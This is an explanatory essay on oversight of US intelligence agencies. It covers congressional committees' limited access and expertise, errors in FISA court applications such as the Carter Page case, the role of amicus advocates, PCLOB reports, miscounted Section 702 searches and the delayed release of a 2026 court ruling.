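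This depends on people noticing that something has happened to them. People who don't know that an agency is watching them can't complain or sue, and a prisoner at a secret site can't write to a senator. Interest groups can't complain on their behalf either, because they lack clearances. Good Authority observes that in intelligence, unlike other policy areas, "Congress is on its own." A lack of complaints, which would be a mildly good sign at a benefits office, is therefore almost no evidence that an intelligence agency is behaving well.

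Insiders do still occasionally expose problems, and they are the usual source when problems come to light. The interrogation study grew out of a newspaper story about the destroyed tapes, and that story presumably depended on somebody who knew about them. Whistleblower laws offer employees an official route, but part of it runs through the institution. In May 2025 an intelligence official filed a complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence. It did not reach members of the Gang of Eight until February 2026. The official's lawyer accused Gabbard's office of obstructing it. Her office denied this and called the complaint baseless. Outsiders can't judge the complaint because it is classified, but a warning that takes nine months to reach Congress is not much use in an emergency.

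### Who has time to learn this

With so few alarms, the intelligence committees ought to patrol more than other committees, but the political scientist Amy Zegart found that they patrol less. In *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, she counted hearings by fifteen congressional committees in five sample years between 1985 and 2005. The intelligence committees held the fewest in all but one of those years. In 2005, the House intelligence committee held 23 hearings, including secret ones, while Energy and Commerce held 77 and Foreign Affairs held 104. The Senate intelligence committee considered an average of six bills a year, compared with 118 for Foreign Relations.

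These counts share some weaknesses with counts of court approvals. The intelligence committees cover a narrower field than Commerce does, so they would probably handle fewer bills even if they worked very hard. Zegart also acknowledges that an agency may drop a plan because it fears a hearing, which from the outside "looks like no oversight at all."

Her figures on expertise are harder to explain away. Only two of the 535 members of Congress who took office in 2009 had worked in an intelligence agency, whereas typically at least a third of the members of the armed services committees have served in the military. Between 1975 and 2008, 30% of Senate Armed Services Committee members served on it for ten years or more, compared with 15% of intelligence committee members. In the House, the figures were 32% and 5%. Both chambers limited how long members could stay on the intelligence committees,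 and the Senate kept its limit until 2005. Bob Graham, a former chairman of the Senate committee, said learning the basics usually took half of a member's eight-year term.

Staff could have made up for this, but the Senate committee had 34 full-time staff in 2007, down from 40 in 1977. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had been barred from auditing the CIA for more than forty years. One staff member guessed that fewer than half of the members came in to read the classified material at all.

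Zegart traces most of this to elections. Few voters ask about intelligence, and members can't tell them about their work. Iowa's senators learn about farming because Iowa's farmers insist on it, but no state has a comparable bloc of voters who care about spy agencies. Hayden called serving on the committee "an act of patriotism" because it never gets a member a new bridge or a paved road.

She concludes that full disclosure alone would probably not improve oversight much, because what members learn from a briefing depends on the questions they ask. The interrogation study partly supports her conclusion. The records mattered enormously, but only because a small group of staff spent more than three years reading them. Her numbers are well over a decade old, and the committees may have improved since. Anyone checking should look at how long members have served and how many technical staff they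 have, rather than at how many hearings they hold.

### Notice in 2025 and 2026

An administration can also limit what the intelligence committees hear by treating an operation as military. The covert action rules exempt "traditional military activities," which no statute defines and which the armed services committees usually oversee. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress does not typically get advance notice of sensitive military activities that support a larger operation. Congress has complained that the military overuses the label "operational preparation of the environment" and so avoids oversight by the intelligence committees.

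Several recent disputes involved military force. After American aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the administration had notified Congress once the planes were safely out. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, objected that Congress should have been involved before the bombs fell. That October, the administration briefed Republican senators, without Democrats, on its strikes against boats it said were carrying drugs. Mark Warner, the Senate committee's senior Democrat, protested at being excluded.

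The same month, President Trump publicly confirmed that he had authorized covert CIA action in Venezuela. In January 2026 American forces captured the country's president, Nicolás Maduro, and the administration told congressional leaders only after the operation had begun. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the administration could not notify Congress beforehand about this kind of mission, and Trump said Congress tends to leak.

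### The case for telling Congress less

There are serious reasons for secrecy. Leaking a raid plan or an informant's name can get people killed, and each additional person who knows adds some risk. Some operations also have to start within hours, which is why the law lets the president approve a covert action up to 48 hours before putting it in writing. Supporters of the Gang of Eight add that its members are powerful and can take an objection straight to the president.

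These are good reasons to keep the group small and sometimes to delay briefing it. They don't justify denying a member one cleared lawyer and a notepad. The need for speed also ends when an operation is over, and it never applied to a program that ran for years, as the interrogations did.

An institution can protect its sources and still give an overseer extensive access. In the interrogation study, the committee agreed to remove the names of junior CIA staff and of the countries that hosted the prisons from anything that left the building. The CIA's own arrangements were harder to justify on grounds of secrecy. Before letting in Senate staff who already had full clearances, it showed all 6.2 million pages to contractors who would otherwise never have seen them. The agency said it was checking for unrelated or privileged material, but the purpose of such a check is to control what an overseer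 gets rather than to prevent leaks.

When Congress revisited the Gang of Eight in 1991, it said it expected the executive branch to restrict knowledge of these operations just as tightly within its own ranks. This suggests a simple test of a claim of secrecy. If hundreds of officials and contractors already know about a program, telling a few cleared committee staff can't increase the danger much.

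### Questions to ask of any overseer

You can usually tell what level of access an overseer has by asking four questions, whether the overseer is a Senate committee or an outside auditor examining an AI model.

- Who selects the material? It is a good sign if the overseer can name records that it found by itself and that the institution had not meant to show it.
- Who holds the computers? If the institution runs them, the overseer needs a written agreement on who may log in, a log of every visit that it can read itself, and its own copies of important documents.
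- Who may bring an expert? The overseer should be able to choose its own engineer or lawyer and get that person cleared in weeks. An expert picked by the institution is closer to another briefing.
- What happens when the institution refuses a request? There should be a deadline and somebody outside the institution who can order it to comply. Feinstein asked the CIA for the complete Panetta review in late 2013, and in January it simply said no.

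## Check who argues against the institution

An overseer with good access can read the whole file and still not notice what is wrong with it. In an ordinary lawsuit, the other side's lawyer has good reason to look for weak claims in a sworn statement and question them in front of the judge. A FISA court judge normally has to find those weaknesses without an opposing lawyer, using papers the government wrote. Declassified court rulings and audits by the Justice Department's inspector general show in some detail what conscientious judges miss under this arrangement.

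### The phone records ruling of 2009

In May 2006 the FISA court allowed the NSA to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, the program Clapper would deny in 2013. The court set a condition that the government itself had proposed: the NSA could search the records only with a phone number it had specific reasons to link to a terrorist group.

The NSA already kept an "alert list" of numbers that interested its counterterrorism analysts, and every day its computers compared the incoming records with the whole list. On 15 January 2009, only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list (about 11%) had passed the test.

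The court had asked about this by requiring a report on the NSA's compliance each time the government wanted a renewal. In the first report, in August 2006, the NSA described the numbers on the list as properly vetted. At a hearing that month, Judge Malcolm Howard said he had reviewed the roughly 18-page report and asked the NSA's witness to affirm that it was accurate. It is hard to see what else he could have done. The NSA gave much the same description in every later report.

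The error seems to have begun as carelessness. An NSA lawyer had circulated a draft and asked colleagues to make sure everything in it was "absolutely true," but the people who knew the system didn't correct it. The agency later admitted no single person had fully understood the system. It also argued that some staff had thought the limits applied only to "archived" data and not to records that had just arrived, an interpretation the court said "strains credulity."

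The court learned the truth because the government reported itself in a notice dated 15 January 2009. The U.S. government (2009) acknowledged that its descriptions had been inaccurate but argued that the court should leave its permission unchanged because it was fixing the problems. Walton, who was handling the case, disagreed. In the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009), he wrote that the NSA had broken the rules so often that this safeguard "has never functioned effectively." He had also learned that 31 analysts had searched the records with 2,373 unvetted foreign numbers in April 2008 without realizing they were using this database. He let the NSA keep collecting records but barred it from searching them for intelligence unless the court approved the search or someone's life was in imminent danger.

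Walton also asked what the program had achieved in nearly three years. The government cited 275 reports to the FBI and three new preliminary investigations. He replied that merely opening a preliminary investigation did not seem very significant. An opposing lawyer would probably have asked the same question at the first renewal.

### The internet ruling of 2011

Under Section 702, the NSA collected some messages directly from internet traffic as it crossed the network, a method called upstream collection. The court had approved this on the understanding that the NSA was picking out individual messages to, from or about a target. On 2 May 2011, the government told the court in a letter that the equipment actually collected whole "transactions," which could contain many messages. If one message in a transaction was to, from or about a target, the NSA collected all of them.

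Judge John Bates then did about as much as a judge can do alone. He sent written questions and follow-up questions, met with senior officials, extended his own deadline three times and held a hearing. To answer his concerns, NSA staff read a random sample of 50,440 transactions from the 13.25 million collected in six months. About a tenth of the sample were bundles, and ten of these contained at least one message sent entirely within the United States. This implied between 2,000 and 10,000 such bundles a year. The NSA gave no estimate for transactions containing a single message, so the court estimated that these included up to 46,000 purely domestic messages a year.

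In the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion*, Bates ruled that the handling of these bundles did not satisfy the statute or the Constitution. He noted in a footnote that this was the third time in less than three years the government had disclosed a "substantial misrepresentation" about a major collection program. One earlier disclosure concerned phone records. In the other, the government admitted that a bulk internet data program had been collecting material outside the court's orders since 2004.

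Lawfare noted that the footnote credits the government with disclosing its own error. The government deserves some credit, since the court would not otherwise have known about the error. The NSA then rewrote its rules, agreeing among other things to keep upstream data for two years by default instead of five. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved the new rules in November 2011, and collection continued without interruption.

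An opposing lawyer might not have caught either problem, because she would have read the same wrong descriptions as the judge, and even the NSA's staff were confused. But she would have had a reason to ask for a demonstration of the equipment. She could have helped more with the question of whether the phone records program was lawful at all. FISA court judges renewed it for years after hearing only from the government. Regular federal courts heard both sides, and Goitein (2026), a lawyer at the Brennan Center, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that three of them later ruled the program unlawful. However, an appeals court threw out one of those rulings on other grounds, and a trial judge in New York had sided with the government before a higher court reversed him.

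### What the Carter Page applications left out

Applications to monitor a single person depend more on facts about that person than on how a system works. In October 2016 the FBI obtained permission to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign, and renewed the permission three times in 2017. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General re-examined the evidence behind all four requests in its *Review of Four FISA Applications* (2019). Its investigators examined more than a million documents and conducted over 170 interviews, Inspector General Horowitz (2019) told a Senate committee.

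The Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's applications to surveil Carter Page, according to WABE's *Justice Department IG Finds Widespread Problems With FBI’s FISA Applications*. Some of the worst were omissions. The FBI had not told the court that another American agency had approved Page as a contact, or that he had given that agency information about his dealings with Russian intelligence officers. This made some of his Russian contacts look more sinister than they might have been. An FBI lawyer altered an email to say that Page was "not a source," and later pleaded guilty to a crime for doing so.

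Four different judges signed the four orders. They could not have known from the papers that a fact was missing, and nobody in the process had the job of looking for facts in Page's favor. The Justice Department later conceded that at least the last two applications lacked sufficient grounds.

### Twenty-nine more applications

The inspector general then checked whether the Page case was unusual. The FBI adopted the Woods Procedures in 2001, after the court complained about inaccurate applications. They require an agent to keep a file with a document supporting each factual statement, and a supervisor to check the file. Reiss Center and Just Security (2020) explain that this internal process is meant to make up for the absence of an opponent in court.

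Auditors visited eight FBI field offices and chose 29 applications from more than 700 that concerned Americans. In March 2020 they reported problems with all 29. The FBI could not find the Woods file for four, and the other 25 had errors or unsupported statements (Gordon, 2020, *Summary*). Those 25 averaged about 20 problems each.

That first memorandum did not assess how serious the problems were, and Just Security asked a panel of experts what to make of this. The final audit, which the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General (2021) published the following year, gave a fuller answer:

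| What the auditors counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Errors in the 29 applications that the Justice Department reported to the court | 209 |
| Errors among those that the department judged material | 4 |
| Further statements without support in the Woods file, though the FBI later found support elsewhere | 209 |
| Missing or incomplete Woods files among more than 7,000 applications from January 2015 to March 2020 | at least 183 |

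The typical application therefore contained about seven errors, and the department considered fewer than one in fifty errors to be material. None of them undermined the court's decision to approve surveillance, according to The Washington Times. Horowitz replied that frequent mistakes damage confidence in the process even when each is minor. He blamed weak review by supervisors and wrote that some officials' public statements showed a "tolerance for error" (Reason's *The FBI's Secret FISA Court Surveillance Applications Are Chock Full of Screw-Ups*).

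The FBI had accepted the 2020 findings. When the final audit came out, Justice Department officials told Fox News that the lapses dated from before the bureau's reforms. In a statement included in a news clipping that the Justice Department released, the FBI also said it had made many of its changes before the audit appeared.

These results are somewhat reassuring about the facts that agents put into applications, but they are much weaker evidence about the facts that agents leave out. An auditor can use a Woods file to check that a statement has a supporting document, but not to find a document outside the file that changes what the statement means. The Page investigators found omissions by reading a million documents about a single case, and nobody did that for the other 29. The department also decided which of its own errors were material, and the auditors had chosen the sample by judgment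 rather than at random.

### How the amicus system works

Congress tried to give the court another voice in 2015, in the USA FREEDOM Act. Appointing an amicus works roughly like this:

1. The presiding judges of the FISA court and of its appeals court, the Court of Review, keep a list of at least five outsiders who can get security clearances.
2. If a judge thinks that a request raises a "novel or significant interpretation of the law," she must appoint somebody from the list, unless she formally finds that this would not be appropriate. In any other case she may appoint an amicus but doesn't have to.
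3. The amicus receives the application, the relevant precedents and whatever other material the judge considers relevant to the task.
4. The amicus then advises the judge. This can mean arguing for privacy and civil liberties, but it can also mean explaining a piece of technology. The law doesn't require the amicus to oppose the government.
5. The judge rules. The government can appeal if it loses, but the amicus can't. The judge may choose to send a legal question to the Court of Review.

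The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts reports seven amicus appointments of five people in 2024, when there were several hundred applications. The appointments may have covered fewer than seven cases, because the count rises when two people work on the same matter or one person follows it to the Court of Review. No judge formally found that year that an amicus would be inappropriate or cause undue delay.

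An amicus can also have an effect without appearing. In 2019, the government dropped or rewrote two applications because the court might appoint an amicus. There were no such cases in 2024.

The appointment rule is aimed at difficult legal questions, but the errors in the Page applications were factual. A routine request with a false or missing fact doesn't look novel. Even on legal questions, a judge who has heard only from the government must first notice that the question is new.

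### An argument that lost and one that won

The FBI's rules for searching Section 702 data are a good test because amici challenged them twice. In 2015 Judge Thomas Hogan appointed Amy Jeffress, a former Justice Department official, to help with the yearly review. She argued that the rules gave Americans too little protection when agents searched for their messages in ordinary criminal investigations. Hogan disagreed and approved the rules, and Jeffress had no right to appeal. He did tell the FBI to report cases in which agents looked at the results of such searches.

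In January 2018 Congress required agencies to keep a record of each search term relating to an American. The FBI proposed to log all its searches without marking which ones concerned Americans. Amici objected that this didn't meet the new requirement, and suggested also requiring agents to write down their reasons before reading the results of a search. Boasberg largely agreed in October 2018. Margulies cites his ruling for the FBI's "routine" and "maximal" use of these searches. The government appealed, and in July 2019 the Court of Review upheld the ruling on record-keeping. The FBI then rewrote its procedures, and Boasberg approved them that September.

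This looks like a real constraint, because the FBI had proposed something weaker and fought to keep it. Congress deserves part of the credit, since the amici could rely on a new statute that Jeffress had lacked. The new rules didn't immediately fix the FBI's behavior. Goitein lists later searches that broke them, including searches for more than 100 people involved in protests over the police killing of George Floyd and thousands of searches connected with the January 2021 attack on the Capitol.

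### The 2024 law and two views of it

Under the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of 2024, the court must now appoint an amicus in its yearly Section 702 reviews unless it finds that this would be inappropriate or would probably cause undue delay. (These reviews may end unless Congress renews Section 702.) The law also limits amici to the specific issues that the court identifies, and requires the court to choose, as far as practicable, people with expertise in intelligence collection as well as in privacy and civil liberties.

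At a Senate hearing on 28 January 2026, two witnesses drew nearly opposite lessons from these changes. Goitein thought the new limits had badly weakened the amici. Much of an amicus's value comes from raising points the judge hasn't considered, so a rule that lets the judge set the agenda "defeats the very purpose" of having one. She expected the expertise requirement to favor former government staff, who may share the government's outlook. She also complained that the court still leaves amici out of too many important cases, and that those it appoints see too little of the underlying material and have no way to get an appeal.

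Adam Klein, a former chairman of the PCLOB, argued that Congress should give the 2024 reforms time to work before making other deep changes. In *Review and Reform*, Klein (2026) lists the required amicus among many new safeguards. A lawyer must now scrutinize every application to monitor an American. Officials must swear to all factual claims, and a renewal must go back to the judge who approved the original request, which did not happen in the Page case. He also cites the inspector general's finding that improper FBI searches of Section 702 data have fallen substantially.

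Klein's evidence is encouraging, but most of it isn't about amici. The number of FBI searches for Americans' information had already fallen steeply before the 2024 law, and the decline can't show whether amici have become more or less useful. Goitein adds that the FBI failed to track one of its search methods, so nobody knows the true number of searches or the error rate. Klein's list answers part of her complaint, because the lawyer who scrutinizes each application sees ordinary cases that no amicus would. But court staff were already writing analyses of applications' weaknesses when the Page requests arrived, and another careful reader of the same papers would probably have missed the same omissions.

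Goitein's objection to former officials seems overstated. Jeffress was one, and she argued against the FBI's rules when there was little sign she would win. Former officials also know which questions embarrass an agency. The limit on issues is harder to defend, since it restricts every amicus, however good.

### An opponent in every case

Goitein asked Congress to pass an amendment by Senators Mike Lee and Peter Welch that would bring amici into more sensitive cases, such as those involving political candidates, religious groups or the press. Amici could see evidence in the target's favor and ask the court to send questions up for appeal. The amendment would also require court-approved procedures for checking the government's accuracy. The Senate adopted an earlier version by 77 votes to 19 in 2020, but the bill it was attached to never became law. The FISA Accountability and Extension Act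 of 2026, which Klein discussed, would remove obstacles that members of Congress and their staff have met when trying to attend the court's proceedings. They would attend as observers, so they could complain afterward but not argue during the proceedings.

Margulies goes further and proposes a permanent public advocate at the court. He would also have senior executive branch officials review each request afresh before a judge sees it. He calls these officials a red team, a term for people assigned to attack their own side's plan.

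The workload no longer seems a serious obstacle. In 2025 there were about five draft applications a week, few enough for a small office to read, although urgent requests would need an exception. A subtler worry is that someone who has to object to everything will soon object out of habit, and the judge will learn to ignore the objections.

In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared small groups in which one member sincerely disagreed with groups in which one member had been told to play devil's advocate. Some of the devil's advocate groups knew that the advocate agreed with the assigned position, some knew that the advocate disagreed with it, and some didn't know the advocate's own view. Sincere dissent stimulated the group's thinking more than any of the three kinds of role-play. In a related experiment published the same year, role-played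 dissent tended to make people think of more reasons for what they already believed.

This warning about staged opposition applies only partly to a court. The experiments measured the thoughts and ideas people came up with in short laboratory discussions, not whether anyone caught a false statement, and the devil's advocates had no secret file to search. Trial lawyers argue for positions others assign them, and judges still take them seriously. If an amicus had produced the record of Page's contact with the other agency, the judge would hardly have cared whether the amicus was sincere. Sincerity probably matters more earlier, when someone has to decide whether to spend another evening looking for that record.

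### Tests for a real opponent

A criminal defense lawyer is a useful standard for judging anyone whom an institution presents as its critic.

| Test | Defense lawyer | FISA court amicus | Red team inside the institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the same file as the institution | Mostly, and prosecutors must hand over important evidence in the defendant's favor | Sees what the judge considers relevant | Often sees everything |
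| Has a client or a duty to oppose | Has a client | Advises the court, and only on issues it identifies | Has an assignment that managers can change |
| Can appeal | Yes, after a conviction | No | Usually only to the same managers |
| Owes the job to someone other than the institution | Yes | Yes, the court makes the choice | No |

The amicus does best on independence and worst on appeal, while a red team may have excellent access but very little independence. An outsider can often learn the most from what happened after the critic lost an important argument. Jeffress lost in 2015 and could not appeal, although other amici got another chance three years later. A critic who has never lost an argument may be very persuasive, but she has more likely been choosing easy ones.

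If an institution will grant only one of these four things, the file is probably the one to ask for. An appeal would not have helped Page's side if the lawyer had never seen the missing records.

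## Check what reaches the public

The FISA court secretly approved the bulk collection of Americans' phone records in May 2006, and the public first heard about it in June 2013, when Snowden leaked a court order. In the seven years between, the intelligence committees knew about the program and Walton found that one of its main safeguards had never worked, but judges kept renewing it. Within two years of the leak, Congress had banned bulk collection. The overseers learned little from the leak, so the episode is a fairly good test of what publication adds.

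### Seven years in secret

The program relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI ask the court for business records relevant to a national security investigation. The government persuaded the judges that everyone's phone records were relevant because they might include a terrorist's contacts. Few people reading the statute would have guessed this. Goitein, quoted in Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026), calls this reading "not a plausible interpretation of the law."

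Wyden and Mark Udall, who both sat on the Senate intelligence committee, tried to warn the public. In September 2011 they wrote to the attorney general that the government was misleading the public about its legal authority for domestic surveillance, as PolitiFact recounts. They wrote again in March 2012. Anyone could read the letters, but the senators couldn't say how the government was secretly interpreting the law, and the program continued.

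After the leak, officials said that the NSA's surveillance had helped to stop more than fifty terrorist plots. Outsiders could not check this, but PCLOB could ask for the classified files on each example. In January 2014 the board reported that it had found no case in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. In one case the records had arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect, but he had not been planning an attack. Three members also concluded that Section 215 did not authorize the program and that the government should end it, while the other two disagreed.

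### The leak and the report

The program took two more years to die:

- In July 2013, seven weeks after the first leak, the House rejected an amendment to cut off the program's money by 217 votes to 205.
- On 17 January 2014, President Obama said he would end the program in its existing form. He also told the NSA to get a judge's approval before searching for a number, except in emergencies. PCLOB published its report six days later.
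- The House passed a reform bill in May 2014. That November its supporters in the Senate fell two votes short of the 60 they needed.
- In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that Section 215 had never authorized the program.
- Section 215 lapsed on 1 June 2015, and the next day the USA FREEDOM Act revived it without bulk collection. Phone companies would keep the records, and the government would need a court order for those connected to a specific search term. The NSA stopped collecting in bulk at the end of November.

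Most of the credit belongs to the leak. The House came within a dozen votes of defunding the program six months before PCLOB published anything. The New York ruling also depended on the leak. The published order named a Verizon company, so the ACLU, as a customer, could show that the NSA had its records. PCLOB could hardly have published a report on a program whose existence was classified.

Snowden's documents showed what the NSA was collecting, but the board's report addressed whether the program was useful. If nobody with access had contradicted the claim that it stopped attacks, that claim would have been a powerful argument in Congress. The board's contribution is hard to separate from that of a review group Obama had appointed, which reached a similar view of the program's value in December 2013. The board had briefed the White House before Obama's speech, so the order of the dates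 understates its influence. The board probably sped up the end of a program that was already in trouble.

Relying on leaks is still a poor option, because someone has to risk prison and nobody weighs the harm of each disclosure beforehand. Snowden's documents also exposed foreign intelligence operations that had nothing to do with Americans' phone records. An overseer that can decide for itself what to publish would give the public much of the same benefit with less risk.

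### What PCLOB gets by publishing

PCLOB can't order an agency to do anything, so its record on Section 702 gives a rough idea of what published advice can achieve. In its July 2014 report, the board judged the core of the program lawful and valuable and made ten recommendations. By early 2016, it counted at least some progress on all 22 recommendations from its two 2014 reports.

ODNI still publishes a yearly count of the NSA intelligence reports based on Section 702 that refer to Americans (4,043 in 2025), and says it does so because the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board recommended it in 2014. The board also asked the NSA for figures that would show how many Americans' communications it collects, but ODNI's yearly report still has no such estimate.

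In September 2023 the board went much further. A three-to-two majority wanted the FISA court to approve searches for Americans' data before agencies could read the results. The intelligence agencies have long opposed this kind of rule, arguing that it would slow urgent investigations. In April 2024 a warrant amendment failed in the House on a 212 to 212 tie, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026). The law that passed that month banned most FBI searches aimed only at finding evidence of a crime. For other searches, it relied mainly on approval by the FBI's own lawyers and supervisors.

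So the agencies mostly accepted advice about paperwork and disclosure, and resisted advice that would have let a judge stop a search. A tied vote is still closer to success than most advisory bodies get. The board's reports also give both sides facts to use in their arguments. In April 2026, after President Trump had dismissed the board's three Democratic members, a staff report supported the view that FBI searches had fallen sharply. It also counted 839 "sensitive" searches in 2025, concerning people such as journalists, candidates and religious groups. That was more than triple the 2024 number, according to Mother Jones.

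### The searches nobody counted

FBI agents can search the messages collected under Section 702 for an American's name, phone number or email address. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025) explains that an agent must first write down the specific facts that make the search likely to find foreign intelligence. A lawyer or supervisor must then approve the search, except in an emergency. The FBI must keep a record of the search term, and the Justice Department reviews each search afterward.

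In spring 2025, ODNI reported that these searches had fallen about 90%, from 57,094 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024. The Associated Press' *Report finds big drop in FBI's use of intelligence database* (2025) called it "a steep decrease." The 2024 law and the FBI's own earlier reforms seemed to be working very well.

The figure of 5,518 was incomplete, and the Justice Department had known of the problem for months. A filter in one of the FBI's systems let an agent choose a case file or phone number from a menu, see a list of everyone who had been in touch with that target, and pick a person to read their messages. Around August 2024, Justice Department lawyers became concerned that picking a person from the list was a search. According to the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), the FBI did not count, track or audit such searches of Americans, and agents did not record their reasons or get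 approval. The department told the court in February 2025, and the FBI switched the filter off. The court described the problem in its opinion of 18 March 2025, but the public could not read the opinion until September. The figure stood for about four months with no published correction.

The Brennan Center concludes that the true number for 2024 is "unknown and likely unknowable." That seems right, but the number of searches probably did fall a lot. To cancel out the fall, agents would have had to search for more than 51,000 additional Americans' identifiers through the filter alone, and if they were already using the filter in 2023, that year's figure is too low as well. The published count can also be too high, because when an agent runs a batch of 50 searches and one concerns an American, the FBI counts all 50. But the FBI counts a search term only once, however many times agents use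 it, which can make the count too low.

The filter's effect on the compliance rate is more troubling. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, defends the 2024 reforms in CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026). He says most of the filter searches would probably have complied with the rules anyway, since agents were choosing from material they had already retrieved properly, but concedes that "we don't have the data." The court's opinion supports this. In a passage quoted by Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026), the Justice Department found that selecting people in the filter "resulted in queries of raw information," and the government lacked the records to tell whether those searches had met the requirements.

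This also weakens the best independent evidence of improvement. In October 2025 the Justice Department's inspector general wrote that the FBI no longer appeared to be engaging in the "widespread noncompliant querying" of a few years before. But Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025) notes that the finding came from oversight reports by the FBI and the Justice Department. An auditor who samples logged searches won't find the ones that nobody logged. The inspector general's review did describe the filter problem, which the published totals didn't show.

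ODNI reports 7,413 FBI searches for 2025, up 34%, and calls the increase slight. Its explanation of how the FBI counts searches covers batches and duplicates but doesn't mention the filter. If press accounts of the court's next yearly ruling are correct, the 2025 figure has a similar gap, as do the NSA and CIA figures.

### Statistics, findings and reasons

An institution can publish a great deal and still leave outsiders unable to check it. How much they can check depends on whether they have statistics, an overseer's findings, or the facts and arguments behind those findings.

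Statistics are the easiest to publish and to misread, because the institution usually decides what counts as one unit. The FBI could report 5,518 searches without falsifying anything because its definition left out one kind of search. Even an accurate number can be impossible to interpret when it fits more than one explanation. FBI searches to find material for the defense in criminal cases and for other litigation rose from 113 to 1,081 in a year. ODNI says that such figures vary with the number and type of cases. Goitein told The American Prospect (2026) that either the FBI had become far more diligent about defendants' rights or agents were misusing this category, and that she thought misuse was more likely.

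A finding is an overseer's conclusion about what happened, such as "the FBI ran searches that it didn't count." It can correct a statistic, but outsiders have to take it on trust, and they can't tell how hard the overseer looked or how large the problem was.

Published reasons let other people act on a finding. Once the 2025 opinion described the menu and the list of names, critics could see that part of the problem was the word "query," the legal term for a search. Goitein now wants Congress to define it as any search for an American's information "no matter where it lives or how it's retrieved." Nobody could have drafted that definition from the annual totals. Published reasons also let outsiders disagree with the judge, which matters in a court where the government is often the only party.

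### The ruling of 17 March 2026

The court's next yearly opinion is still secret. Outsiders know about it only from the press, unclassified talking points that the administration sent to Congress, and hints by senators who have read it. The New York Times reported in April that the judge had approved another year of Section 702 collection but objected to filtering tools at several agencies. The judge reportedly held that narrowing a set of results to one American's messages is a search for that American, and told the agencies to rebuild the tools. In the milder wording of the talking points, which Nextgov/FCW obtained, the approach "could present deficiencies", and the government had until 16 April to fix it or appeal. The Justice Department chose to appeal, according to CyberScoop.

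Wyden has also warned about a secret legal interpretation of Section 702 that several administrations have used. Some reporters thought he meant the March ruling, but Mother Jones' sources said the warning was about a different opinion.

The court's recent opinions on Section 702 reached the public at quite different speeds:

| Date of opinion | What the court did | Date of release | Days in between |
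|---|---|---|---|
| 20 February 2025 | Refused a new program aimed at drug trafficking | 19 August 2025 | 180 |
| 18 March 2025 | Renewed the main program and described the FBI's filter | 12 September 2025 | 178 |
| 9 April 2025 | Approved the drug program after changes | 19 August 2025 | 132 |
| 17 March 2026 | Renewed the main program and reportedly objected to filters at several agencies | Unreleased on 28 November 2026 | More than 256 |

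The 2025 releases count in the government's favor because they suggest the administration can publish unwelcome rulings. One opinion was a refusal and another exposed a serious failure at the FBI, yet ODNI published all three within 180 days of issue, two of them just before that limit. One difference in 2026 is that Congress was deciding whether to renew Section 702, and a ruling about broken rules could have changed votes. The appeal might explain some of the delay, though ordinary courts routinely publish rulings that are under appeal.

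The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee had asked for the ruling to be released by 15 May, before that debate. The Intercept (2026) reported that their letter was a concession to Wyden, who had wanted a shorter extension of the program than the 45 days the Senate passed. The letter set no penalty for ignoring the request. The date passed without a release, and Wyden's office complained in *Wyden Statement on Trump Administration Ignoring Request from Senate Intelligence Committee Leadership* that the executive branch had ignored the committee's leaders. Section 702 lapsed in June with the ruling still secret.

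In July, senators asked Todd Blanche, now attorney general, in writing whether he would declassify the ruling by the 180-day deadline. He answered "Yes." Jay Clayton, now the Director of National Intelligence, said before his confirmation that the government was "working arduously" on it. The deadline passed on 13 September. Baratta (2026) notes in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that Clayton's office is responsible for releasing the ruling. On 26 October, Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff gave Blanche and Clayton until 6 November to explain the delay and name the officials responsible, according to VPNLab.io's *Senators say the Trump administration is illegally hiding a FISA court ruling* (2026).

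The 180 days ran out by the end of October even if they are counted from the start of the declassification review, as a lawyer for the government might argue, rather than from the date of the ruling. The committee's leaders wrote at the start of May that the review was already under way.

EPIC requested the ruling under the public records law on 7 October, and ODNI agreed eight days later to handle the request quickly. Rijo (2026), in *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*, reports that ODNI then didn't answer two emails, and that EPIC sued on 24 November. The ruling was still unpublished four days later. EPIC points out that the court's order is now the only legal document allowing the program to continue. Americans therefore can't read the current legal basis for a surveillance program they are subject to.

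Such suits are slow, and judges usually defer to the government on what is properly classified. When EFF sued for Bates's 2011 ruling on internet surveillance, the Justice Department told it to ask the FISA court, although that court had earlier sent the ACLU to the Justice Department (Mother Jones, *Justice Department Fights Release of Secret Court Opinion Finding Unconstitutional Surveillance*, 2013). EFF's lawyer called this "a bizarre catch-22." The government released the ruling in August 2013, nearly two years after Bates wrote it and two months after Snowden's first leak.

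### The case for redaction

Officials have a good argument for withholding some information. When ODNI (2025) released the March 2025 opinion, it explained that the blacked-out passages mostly described particular targets, techniques and technology. A foreign spy who learned which services the NSA can read would stop using them. George Barnes, a former deputy director of the NSA, told CyberScoop that even publicizing the program's successes "choreographed to the adversary what we could do." Officials find this kind of harm hard to prove in public because disclosing the evidence would cause more harm.

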